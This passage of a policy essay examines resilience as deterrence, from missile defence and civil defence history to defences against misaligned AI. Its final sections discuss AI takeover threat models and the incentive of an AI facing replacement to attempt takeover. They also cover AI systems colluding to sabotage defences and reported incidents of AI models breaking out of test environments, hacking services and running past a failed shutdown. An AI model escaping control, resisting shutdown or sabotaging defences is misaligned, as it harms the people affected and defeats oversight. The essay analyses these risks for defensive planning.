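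Recovery does not depend on which flaw the attacker used. If a hospital has shown that it can treat patients for two weeks with paper records, a rival gains little from knowing this, because a cyberattack can't disable paper records. The rival could still look for something else to attack.

Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that a rival thinks it has a 90% chance of breaking into a power company and that a successful attack would cut supply for 60 days. The expected outage is

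0.9 × 60 = 54 days.

If the company demonstrates that it can recover in two days, the rival's expected outage falls to

0.9 × 2 = 1.8 days,

even if the rival remains just as sure that it can break in. To achieve the same reduction by showing that its software is secure, the company would have to convince the rival that the chance of a break-in was only 3%.

Some details of recovery still need protection, such as which accounts control the backups. The company can publish how long recovery took and how many customers it reconnected without publishing the steps.

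### Bluffing

Because deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, a government might be tempted to claim defences it does not have, and appearances can mislead. Holmes recounts how the strategist Edward Luttwak observed that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck, in plain view. American ships had better weapons but looked less impressive because they hid them inside their hulls. Similarly, a control room full of screens may impress visitors more than a shed full of spare parts.

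The best-known deceptions added false details to something real. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it misleading information about how they worked. Green and Long report that in 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter the aircraft. A defender could similarly publish a true recovery time and plant decoy servers.

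Claiming resilience that a country doesn't have is much riskier. A rival can test the claim by disrupting a single port and timing the repair, whereas nobody could easily test claims about stealth aircraft. If the repair takes three weeks instead of the promised three days, the rival will also doubt the country's true claims.

A convincing bluff can also have unwanted effects. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosures can provoke competitors into spending on countermeasures to something they only half understand. That may be welcome in an arms competition, but a rival could respond to exaggerated cyber defences by spending more on AI that breaks them.

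### False confidence at home

Governments can also deceive themselves about how well their secret systems will work. Green and Long describe classified war games in which participants are told only that a secret weapon exists and will work. One American wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a completely secret system may perform badly because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. For example, an emergency control network that only a few officials know about could fail when large numbers of engineers first have to use it.

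Public success can be dangerous in a similar way, because a minister whose team does well at Locked Shields may conclude that the country's hospitals are ready, even though the hospitals did not take part. Tammsoo cites the argument that points-based exercises do not measure the behaviour and cooperation that make a defence succeed. Unannounced drills at hospitals would be a better check, and the results would be useful even if the government never published them.

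Concealment can also make the rival overconfident. As Long points out, if both sides hide their strengths, both may be too optimistic about a war, which makes deterrence more likely to fail. A rival that did not know about a country's manual controls might launch an attack that achieved little, leaving both countries worse off than if the controls had been revealed.

### When a published test finds a weakness

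North American power companies faced this problem in March 2026. The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, an exercise in November 2025. In one scenario, drones attacked a transformer station and a switchyard at a nuclear power station. The organiser, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), released its lessons on 2 March, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

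One awkward lesson, reported by Utility Dive, was that power companies can detect drones but are reluctant to stop them in flight because of aviation law. A NERC executive said that companies could deal with a drone only once it was safely on the ground, "which is often too late". Iran had been using drones successfully against American forces, and the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly urged energy companies to increase security.

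Publishing this was probably still sensible, because Iran could already read American aviation law and the companies could not fix the problem alone. NERC used the report to ask the American and Canadian governments which countermeasures were legal and what help they would provide. A law passed in December had already given state and local police more power to act against drones.

The case for delaying publication is stronger when the weakness is secret and the owner can repair it. If a test shows that one password opens 30 substations, the company should change the password before anyone publishes the result. It can then repeat the test and publish both totals, such as 60 of 100 sites passing in spring and 90 in autumn. A rival can also see from the improvement that weaknesses it finds today may not last.

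A government that publishes only its successes will eventually lose credibility, because rivals will treat silence as a sign of failure. It could avoid this by announcing before each test when it will publish the overall result, leaving enough time to make urgent repairs first.

### A detailed internal policy and a short public one

Gekker and colleagues propose splitting American policy on deterring theft and sabotage of AI systems into two documents. A largely classified internal policy would guide government agencies in detail. A short public statement, meant to influence adversaries, would deliberately include less detail. They warn that publicly naming AI assets as strategic targets could advertise their value and vulnerability.

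A resilience policy could use the same division. The public statement might include a promise that every region can restore water and power within three days and that auditors test 20 companies a year. The internal policy would list which substations to repair first, where spare parts are, which companies failed the tests and who can order a shutdown.

The public half would need to be more precise than a threat of punishment. A government can be vague about how it might retaliate to keep its options open, but a rival cannot check a vague assurance that the country's power grid is resilient. A published recovery time also reaches attackers the government has not identified, which helps because, as Rusinaitė notes, deterrence is hard to communicate when it is unclear who needs deterring.

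The two documents can become inconsistent, especially if different departments write them. Green and Long recommend a single committee, with its own staff, to oversee secret programmes that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies now manage separately. A similar office for resilience could compare each public promise with the latest confidential tests. If the government promises recovery in three days and the tests show it would take ten, the office would have to get the repairs funded or the promise corrected before a rival discovered the difference.

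## Whether defences calm a rival or provoke it

Once a rival accepts that a country's defences work, it may start to wonder what the country plans to do with that protection. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades about whether missile defences and bomb shelters made war more or less likely. The argument has returned with Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

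### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a window alarm only burglars, but the strong navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its sea lanes open could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a large navy of its own, Britain saw it as a weapon for an invasion.

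How severe the dilemma is depends on two questions. One is whether a rival can tell defence from offence. A fixed fort can't cross a border, but a tank can. The other is whether the offence-defence balance favours defence or attack. Jervis combines the answers into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't tell defence from offence | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm like aggressors | States alarm each other, but all can still be fairly safe |
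| Rivals can tell defence from offence | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may pay | Safest |

The cost of defence relative to attack affects whether an arms race dies out. Suppose one state spends 100 on new forces. If defence is cheap, its neighbour might restore its own safety by spending 50, and the first state might respond with 25. If each response kept halving, the total would never exceed 200. If attack is cheap, the neighbour might need to spend 150 and the first state 225, and each response would keep growing.

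Resilience can also calm the state that has it. Jervis argues that a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence of a threat before it reacts. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, for example, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead. In the simple model above, a state's own resilience reduces its fear.

### How a shield can make a first strike thinkable

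Nuclear weapons reversed the usual meanings of offence and defence. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on the threat of retaliation. Jervis therefore counts missiles that can only hit cities as defensive, since a state could credibly use them only after an attack on itself or its closest allies. He counts a shield over cities as offensive, because it would free its owner from the fear of retaliation.

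Suppose a state has 100 perfect interceptors and its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival attacks first, 900 warheads get through and the shield hardly matters. But if the shielded state attacks first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads, only 100 remain, and the shield can stop them all. The shield therefore helps its owner most if the owner strikes first, even if it built the shield with no such plan. In a crisis, the rival might fire early because it fears losing its weapons.

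To get 100 warheads through after a first strike, the rival could double its arsenal to 2,000. It could also hide its existing weapons better, so that a first strike destroyed only 80% of them. Hiding weapons does not threaten the other side's cities any further, but adding warheads to existing missiles may be quicker.

### The ABM Treaty

The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack was immoral. The Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow, and the United States soon began building its own.

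In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. Two years later they agreed on one site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, while the United States closed its site in North Dakota in 1976, within months of completing it. A separate agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

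Even Moscow's small missile defence system provoked expensive responses. Britain spent about £1 billion modifying its submarine missiles so that they could still reach the city. The United States had begun to put several warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and it kept them after the treaty. Those warheads created a new danger, because one missile could destroy several of the other side's missiles in their silos.

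### Reagan's initiative and Nitze's test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme into weapons such as lasers and interceptors in space, initially expected to cost $26 billion over six years. Soviet officials argued that they would have to build more missiles if SDI went ahead, according to a senior American diplomat's note in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

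In February 1985, Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze announced conditions for deploying any missile defence system. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), the system had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that an extra unit of defence had to cost less than the extra offence needed to beat it.

Suppose each extra warhead costs 1 and stopping it costs 3. If both sides spend another 300, the attacker adds 300 warheads and the defender can stop 100 of them, so 200 more get through. If both spend another 600, 400 more get through. The defender would have to spend 900 to stop the first 300 warheads. If stopping a warhead cost only 0.5, the defender could stop all 300 for 150, and the attacker would have little reason to build them.

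Supporters and opponents of the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) disagreed about how much countermeasures would cost relative to the defence itself. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quotes a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2% as much as SDI, and argues that they would cost far more than critics expected. Neither estimate could be reliable, because the weapons did not exist.

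Nitze's survivability condition concerns defences that an enemy can destroy first. A satellite that is easy to shoot down invites an attack at the start of a crisis, and its owner may feel pressure to act before losing it. This is a current problem for any shield in orbit. German intelligence reports suggest that Russia could deploy a nuclear weapon in space within two months, which the Kremlin denies, according to Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*

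Nitze's cost test leaves out how rich each side is. An AI leader with ten times its rival's income could more easily afford 900 than the rival could afford 300. The leader might then build a defence that fails the test and still win the spending contest.

SDI did not lead to the build-up that Soviet officials had threatened. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to sweeping nuclear cuts at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. Gorbachev later dropped this demand, and the two countries signed major arms reduction treaties in 1987 and 1991. But the United States never deployed the shield, so the episode is weak evidence about how Moscow would have reacted to one that worked.

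### Russia and China after the American withdrawal

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, saying it needed protection from states such as North Korea and Iran. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. But the two countries had signed another arms-reduction treaty a month earlier, and Russia's deployed arsenal continued to shrink.

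Russia's response was clearer in the kinds of weapon it developed. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled six new weapons, several designed to get around missile defences. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) describe the new delivery systems as a direct response to the American withdrawal. Cole reports that technical problems and delays have affected some of the six. The response has therefore been slow and only partly successful, even though the American system it was meant to defeat is still small.

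Golden Dome is far more ambitious. Trump's January 2025 order called for protection against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since described a narrower start. By 2028 the system should protect against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on American leaders, with more advanced technology following by 2035. Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully carried out the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

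The first stage would do little against a full Russian attack, but Lamb and Grego argue that rivals react to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do today. The Pentagon has kept the design secret and refused to brief even the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Chinese planners more reason to prepare for a larger version.

In the *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and warned that some nuclear states might strike first and then use missile defences to stop what was left of the retaliation. Their concern has some basis, because the Golden Dome order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Putin and Xi repeated the objection in Beijing this May, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold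 the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

Governments also use a rival's defences to justify weapons they already wanted. In August a Russian military commentator presented tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to Golden Dome because it would fly low, beneath interceptors in orbit (Mulko, 2026, *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса*). But Putin announced Burevestnik in 2018, before Trump ordered Golden Dome. Most of the recent growth in China's nuclear arsenal, which has roughly tripled since 2020 by American estimates, also came before the order. Earlier American defences may have contributed to that growth, along with better American conventional weapons and China's wish for higher status.

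### The case for missile defence

Not all supporters of missile defence want to escape retaliation. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* argued in 1985 that defences could protect a country's own retaliatory forces, limit the damage from a war, and stop an accidental launch or an attack by a smaller country. Interceptors around missile silos fit well with deterrence because they make a first strike against their owner less likely to succeed. Jervis notes that some arms controllers supported them while opposing interceptors around cities.

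Golden Dome's first stage could be calming in a similar way. A president who expects to survive a surprise attack can take an hour to check a warning instead of deciding in minutes. A shield against a single missile could also keep a technical fault from starting a war. Both benefits are largest if the system is visibly too small to stop a major power's retaliation.

Interceptors that hit missiles just after launch would probably provoke a rival. They have only minutes to act, and Lamb and Grego expect them to make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. The rival might automate its own forces too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces, for instance by launching on a warning from an algorithm, if they doubt that those forces would survive an attack. The argument is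 plausible, but there is very little evidence yet about how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear forces.

### Shelters and evacuation

Civil defence raised the same worry as interceptors, because a government that could evacuate its cities might be less afraid of war. Jervis includes such passive protection among the measures that could free a state to change the status quo.

In the 1970s several American analysts claimed that the Soviet Union was close to this point. T. K. Jones, a Boeing researcher who later joined the Reagan administration, argued that evacuation and simple shelters could limit Soviet deaths in a nuclear war to a few per cent of the population. He later told a journalist that Americans could survive too, if they had enough shovels to dig shelters.

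The CIA was more cautious. In 1978 it estimated that Soviet blast shelters could hold at least 10 to 20% of the urban population, as well as about 110,000 leaders. Without time to prepare, the country would suffer well over 100 million casualties. With a week or more to evacuate the cities and protect the evacuees, it might reduce them to the low tens of millions. The CIA concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident in these defences and so were unlikely to take greater risks because of them.

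The United States had far fewer shelters and planned to rely on evacuation. A 1978 directive by President Jimmy Carter gave civil defence several aims, including making it harder for the Soviet Union to coerce the United States in a crisis. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion programme under which about 150 million people would leave likely target areas. Officials estimated that about 80% of Americans could survive a large attack with the programme, compared with about 40% without it.

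These estimates depended on about a week's warning, cooperative drivers and rural towns that could feed the evacuees, and mostly left out later deaths from hunger and disease. The attacker could also wait until people had to go home, or target the places they had gone. Many local governments refused to take part, Congress cut the funding, and officials gave up on the evacuation plans in the mid-1980s.

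An evacuation could itself have caused a crisis. If people had started leaving Moscow, the American government would have had to consider whether the Soviet Union was about to attack. One purpose of the American plan was to match a Soviet evacuation, so each government might have taken the other's precautions as proof that war was coming.

There is little sign that either superpower built more missiles because of the other's public shelters. Both were modernising their forces for other reasons. Bunkers for Soviet leaders had a clearer effect. Carter's 1980 nuclear targeting directive gave more weight to threatening those leaders directly. But the public programmes were probably never good enough to show how a rival would respond to civil defence that worked.

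Finland's shelters can hold most of its population, but they have caused no comparable alarm because Finland has no nuclear weapons to launch while its people shelter. The same shelters can look threatening in a nuclear-armed country such as the United States or Russia.

### Which AI-era defences threaten retaliation

The table applies these lessons to defences against a rival with better AI. The entries are judgements.

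| Defence | Could it weaken a rival's retaliation? | Can a rival see that it is defensive? | Is it cheaper to add than to beat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators and clean air | Not nuclear retaliation | Yes | Often, since the same equipment works against many airborne diseases |
| Memory-safe or proved software | Only cyber retaliation | Yes, if the code is public | Yes, for the flaws it rules out |
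| Offline backups and manual operation | Only cyber retaliation | Mostly | Often, since one backup covers many attacks |
| Missile interceptors | Yes | No, if they could protect cities | Not so far, against a major power |
| Tracking of missile submarines | Yes | Rarely | Uncertain |
| AI that enters rival networks to stop attacks | Yes, if it reaches military command systems | No | Uncertain |

Respirators, safe software and backups do well on Nitze's test because they don't have to match attacks one by one. If a rival finds 50 more flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital does not need 50 more backups. The backups are also survivable if they are kept offline in several places.

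Submarine tracking is ambiguous because navies also hunt submarines to protect merchant ships. Jervis thought it would be difficult, but not impossible, to design a force that protected shipping without endangering Soviet missile submarines.

The defence most easily mistaken for preparation for an attack is AI that enters other countries' networks. Since 2018 the American armed forces have had a policy of "defending forward", which includes disrupting cyberattacks at their source. An AI agent might enter a Chinese military network, find a tool for attacking American power stations and disable it. If Chinese engineers discovered the agent, they could not easily tell whether it was also there to block orders to China's missile forces. AI could also work so fast that it entered hundreds of networks before any official had considered how the intrusions would look.

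A defence inside its owner's networks avoids this problem. It may miss some attacks that an agent in the rival's network would have stopped, but backups and manual operation can limit the damage.

### A leader with nothing to fear

Even harmless-looking defences could encourage aggression if only the strongest state had them. Jervis warns that a state whose superior power makes it invulnerable can use that safety to exploit others. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border against France, the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies. The forts could not move, but they left Germany freer to threaten its eastern neighbours. Similarly, Egypt could attack Israel in 1973 only because air defences covered its advancing troops.

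An AI leader could gain a similar freedom without a missile shield. If the United States had held two years' supply of rare earths in 2025, for example, China would have had less leverage in the tariff dispute. Secure software would protect the leader from a weaker state's cyberattacks, which might be the weaker state's only means of retaliation.

This objection has less force between nuclear powers. Stockpiles and backups would not save Los Angeles from a Chinese warhead, so the leader would still have a strong reason not to threaten China's survival. The objection matters more for countries without nuclear weapons, and for demands too small to risk a nuclear war over.

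Jervis describes a better arrangement, in which a state can survive being cheated but would lose a lot if cooperation ended for good. A leader could, for example, keep a six-month stock of essential medicines and continue to buy them from its rival. It could then ignore a sudden threat, but a permanent break would still harm it.

The order in which countries build their defences also matters. If the trailing states become resilient first, the leader has less to gain from coercion. If the leader becomes resilient first, it may have a few years in which it can harm others without being harmed in return.

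### Sharing defences with a rival

One way to avoid provoking a rival is to give it the same protection. Reagan repeatedly offered to share SDI technology with the Soviet Union. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. A future president could also have withdrawn the offer, and the Soviet Union could have studied the technology to learn how to defeat it.

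Nitze hoped the United States and the Soviet Union would jointly manage a gradual transition from nuclear threats to what he called "mutual assured security". But perfect shields on both sides would still leave the weaker state less safe than the stronger one. If neither side's missiles could get through, the side with more drones, ships and factories would regain the advantage that the threat of nuclear retaliation had taken away. In an AI race, that side would probably be the leader.

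Civil defences are easier to share. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which the United States also supported. But the Soviet Union was secretly producing smallpox as a weapon at the same time, according to a defector who had helped run the weapons programme. Sharing the vaccine therefore made both countries safer from the natural disease without proving that either had peaceful intentions.

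An AI leader could share respirator designs, vaccines, software patches and proofs. The model that found the software flaws could also be used for attack, but the leader would not have to share it. The American government could not take back a patch once a Chinese hospital had installed it, so this kind of sharing would be more durable than Reagan's promise to share missile defences with the Soviet Union.

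Where sharing is too risky, rivals could limit the defences that alarm them most and leave the rest unrestricted. In 1922 Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. The Americans refused to limit Hawaii's defences, arguing that these defences posed no threat to Japan. A similar agreement today might restrict interceptors in orbit and AI agents in nuclear command networks, while leaving each country free to protect its hospitals and water supply. Inspectors could count satellites much more easily than they could search for hidden software. The 1922 limits ended at the end of 1936, after Japan decided it wanted a larger navy.

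## Protection against AI systems outside human control

Most of the defences described so far assume that the adversary is a government, which can study its rival's preparations and decide that coercion is not worthwhile. An AI system that nobody controls could attack through the same unpatched software, crowded buildings and fragile power grids. Defences against a rival's AI should therefore also hinder a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

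### How a runaway AI differs from a rival state

A backup generator keeps an operating theatre lit whether a foreign spy agency or a runaway AI cut the power. Such defences may matter more against the AI, because an AI that had just escaped human control would probably have to rely on hacking, disease or persuasion at first, while a state also has missiles, factories and an army.

But a runaway AI also differs from a rival state in ways that weaken some defences:

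- It may already be inside. A rival has to break into a port's network, but the port may have given the AI an administrator's account so that it could schedule the cranes.
- It may have built the defences. If one model wrote a water company's patches, tested them and drafted the emergency plan, a weakness it left in the first could survive the other two.
- It may not respond to threats. It has no cities, voters or export industries to lose, and nobody may know what it values.

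Much of the benefit of payoff denial comes from being able to refuse a demand, but an AI that wanted to remove people from power might never make one.

### Keeping recovery possible

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. Governments can plan a response to the first kind, but they have to prevent the second because no response would help.

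Among the costly cases, he distinguishes hostile AI from accidents, such as automated systems that react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. An accident calls for circuit breakers, which work like the automatic trading halt in a falling stock market and can be reset quickly. Against a hostile AI, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they confirmed the threat was gone.

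| Severity | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Shutting down networks and data centres | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

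The first aim of resilience in this framework is to turn "impossible" cases into "extremely costly" ones. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders do not need to outsmart a superintelligence if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. For example, every large power station could have a shutdown control that works only by hand, and restarting the station could require two people to identify themselves in person. Hardware built into robots could stop them from working unless they regularly received a coded permit from equipment that people control.

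An AI facing such controls would have to persuade people to help it, which is less certain than exploiting a software flaw. If it had a 10% chance of persuading each of two operators, and the chances were independent, it would persuade both only 1% of the time. But one convincing fake order from headquarters might fool both, so the operators would need separate ways to check it.

These are examples, and Gruetzemacher says experts would have to work out the details and compile a much longer list. He doesn't know which organisation could manage the task. Many of the measures would achieve little if only a few countries adopted them.

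### Making an emergency shutdown bearable

The second purpose of resilience is to reduce the harm people do to themselves when they stop an AI. Cutting off power and communications could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so a president might hesitate until it was too late to stop the AI.

Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage needed to justify a measure should roughly match the damage the measure itself would do. A simple version of this rule also takes account of uncertainty. A government should order a shutdown if

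p > C / H

where p is the chance that the threat is real, C is the harm from the shutdown and H is the harm that the shutdown would prevent. If H is 1,000 and C is 600, the government has to be more than 60% sure. If food stocks, backup power and spare medicines reduce C to 100, it can act once it is more than 10% sure. Evidence in the first hours would probably be weak, so this difference could decide whether anyone acts in time.

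A lower threshold also means more false alarms. A government that acted whenever it was just over 10% sure would be wrong almost nine times out of ten, and people might stop cooperating after two or three unnecessary blackouts.

The shutdown could also last much longer than most emergency plans allow. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might start operating again when power and networks return, so engineers would have to remove it first. Sweden asks households to prepare for a week without help, but checking or replacing a country's computers could take months.

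A national off switch could also help a hostile state. If a rival's agents triggered it, they would cause the blackout that the country's other defences were meant to prevent.

### Whether resilience could deter an AI

Gruetzemacher claims that both kinds of resilience would also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover, because the AI would find the attempt harder to plan and would expect people to go through with a shutdown. He argues this in three short paragraphs and cites no evidence.

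The logic resembles that of deterring a state. Suppose that an AI gets V if a takeover succeeds, nothing if it fails, and W if it never tries. With a chance of success s, it would try if

s > W / V

Suppose V is 100 and W is 30, so the AI will try only if its chance of success is above 30%. If resilience lowers that chance from 40% to 10%, the AI holds back. But if its developer plans to replace it next month, W might be only 2. The AI would then try at any chance above 2%, so the same defences would not deter it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems expecting replacement may take significant risks.

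Making shutdowns less disruptive could also lower W. An AI that expects officials to switch it off at the first suspicion has less to lose by acting early, much as a state that fears losing its missiles may fire them first. Deterrence could also only delay an attempt, because an AI might wait until companies had dismissed the staff who knew how to run the power grid by hand.

Deterrence cannot prevent accidents, because they involve no intent, and a threat to shut down the power grid has no effect if the AI thinks the government is bluffing. However, a capable AI would probably understand published evidence of resilience better than a foreign ministry would. Deterrence is a possible benefit of these defences, but it is too uncertain to be the reason for paying for them.

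### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the worse one, a misaligned superintelligence called Consensus-1 gains control of the American and Chinese economies and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

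In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He points out that the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germicidal lamps and sensors.

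He suggests that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

In a population without immunity, one person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would stop even measles from spreading. But Buterin gives a range of 10- to 20-fold, and a tenfold reduction would not always be enough. The disappointing Australian trial of germicidal lamps suggests that the reduction would be smaller in real buildings.

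Buterin sets three conditions for such defences to work:

1. Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences at once.
3. It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He hopes to meet the third by giving people, or at least the main decision-makers, AI advisers that are loyal to them. He doesn't expect a clean victory for humanity, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position. This is plausible because such an AI has a high W and could lose a lot by attacking, but it depends on the AI expecting to keep its position.

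### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation by a friendly AI could foil any particular method of attack, and that the outcome might be more like a messy war than a clean strike. But he expects the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business by then. The misaligned AI would be designing the world's defences. It could put money into many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it, and people would disagree about whether this was sabotage or an ordinary difference over priorities.

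Abram Demski, replying to the same post, thinks that Buterin overlooks the possibility of an alliance among all the best AI systems, which could fail to produce an important defence or produce a poor version of it. He adds that having more companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

Tom Davidson suggests that a company could test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some reason to suspect the AI. Davidson admits that companies are unlikely to make this effort. The test would also become weaker as AI surpassed the experts, because they couldn't notice that the AI had left out an idea no person would have thought of.

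Formal verification offers some protection even if an untrustworthy AI wrote the proof. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, doubts this would hold against a superintelligence, which might exploit bugs in the proof checker or lead people to misunderstand what it had proved. His objection applies much less to the AI of 2026. Proofs that people publish and check now could still be useful later, as could air filters that a laboratory has tested with ordinary instruments.

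### Whether six months is too far behind

Kokotajlo thinks that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making it trustworthy would set that company back more than three months.

Davidson replies that a six-month lag seems tolerable, because takeovers and broad physical defences both take years to carry out. Whether he is right depends on the kind of attack. A trailing defender is ready in time if

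lag + time to deploy the defence < time to prepare the attack

Davidson's argument is strongest for attacks that need factories. If a robot army takes three years to build and the defences against it take two, a defender that starts six months late still finishes six months early. But if a cyberattack takes a month to prepare, the same defender is too late, even if it can install every patch in a day. Only defences already in place, such as paper records and respirators, would help against faster attacks.

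Surviving the first attack might not be enough. Kokotajlo says that France would have to protect its power grid from hackers and also defeat the robot forces that Consensus-1 had built in the United States and China.

Publicly available models may be too far behind the leader to restrain it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander argues that this will happen if AI goes from human level to superintelligence within a year or two. Buterin largely accepts the premise that defence is unrealistic when one project gets very far ahead, and he wants AI to spread widely to prevent such a lead.

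A close race has dangers of its own. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional scenario in which two American companies are only a month behind the leader. The leader's misaligned AI allies with a Chinese company's AI. When the American government orders its shutdown, it offers its services to dozens of other governments, telling them that the United States wants to dominate them. Fear of American domination is a believable motive for accepting. A country that felt safe from American coercion would have less reason to accept, so payoff denial could reduce the danger of loss of control, separately from any protection that filters or patches provide.

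Misaligned systems might also turn against each other. Davidson notes that only one would need to report the rest, perhaps in return for a reward. Offering a reward would raise W, and it resembles Schelling's condition that a rival who complies should not suffer anyway. Lukas Finnveden supports trying this but doubts that people would offer enough or could tell which AI was honest.

Defenders also have to obey the law. A security company's AI can legally remove an intruder from a client's servers, but it usually can't break into a stranger's computer to delete another copy. Police powers generally end at the border, and an army that acted abroad could start a war. A runaway AI could ignore the law and steal money and computing power. But defenders have legitimate budgets, public trust and the cooperation of officials, and a government could prepare emergency powers in advance. A hospital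 needs no such powers to protect its own systems, which is another advantage of resilience over hunting down an AI.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The system obtained some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's own AI helped detect the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. They found no sign of tampering with public models.

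The investigation nearly stalled because commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company advises others to have such a model ready before an attack.

Hugging Face did not initially know who had breached its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The models had broken out of a test environment and had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face's good defences limited the damage it suffered, but they could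 not stop the models at their source or protect the other four services.

This incident was far from a takeover, and it offers little evidence about what would deter one. But it shows why the investigator's AI should be independent of the attacker's. If Hugging Face had relied on an OpenAI model, it would unknowingly have been using one OpenAI system to investigate another.

Outside defences would have helped even less on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model reached the live internet during training and used a public chatbot. The chatbot company would probably have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not get online, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according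 to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But if the model had attacked a hospital in that time, the hospital's ability to work offline would have mattered a great deal.

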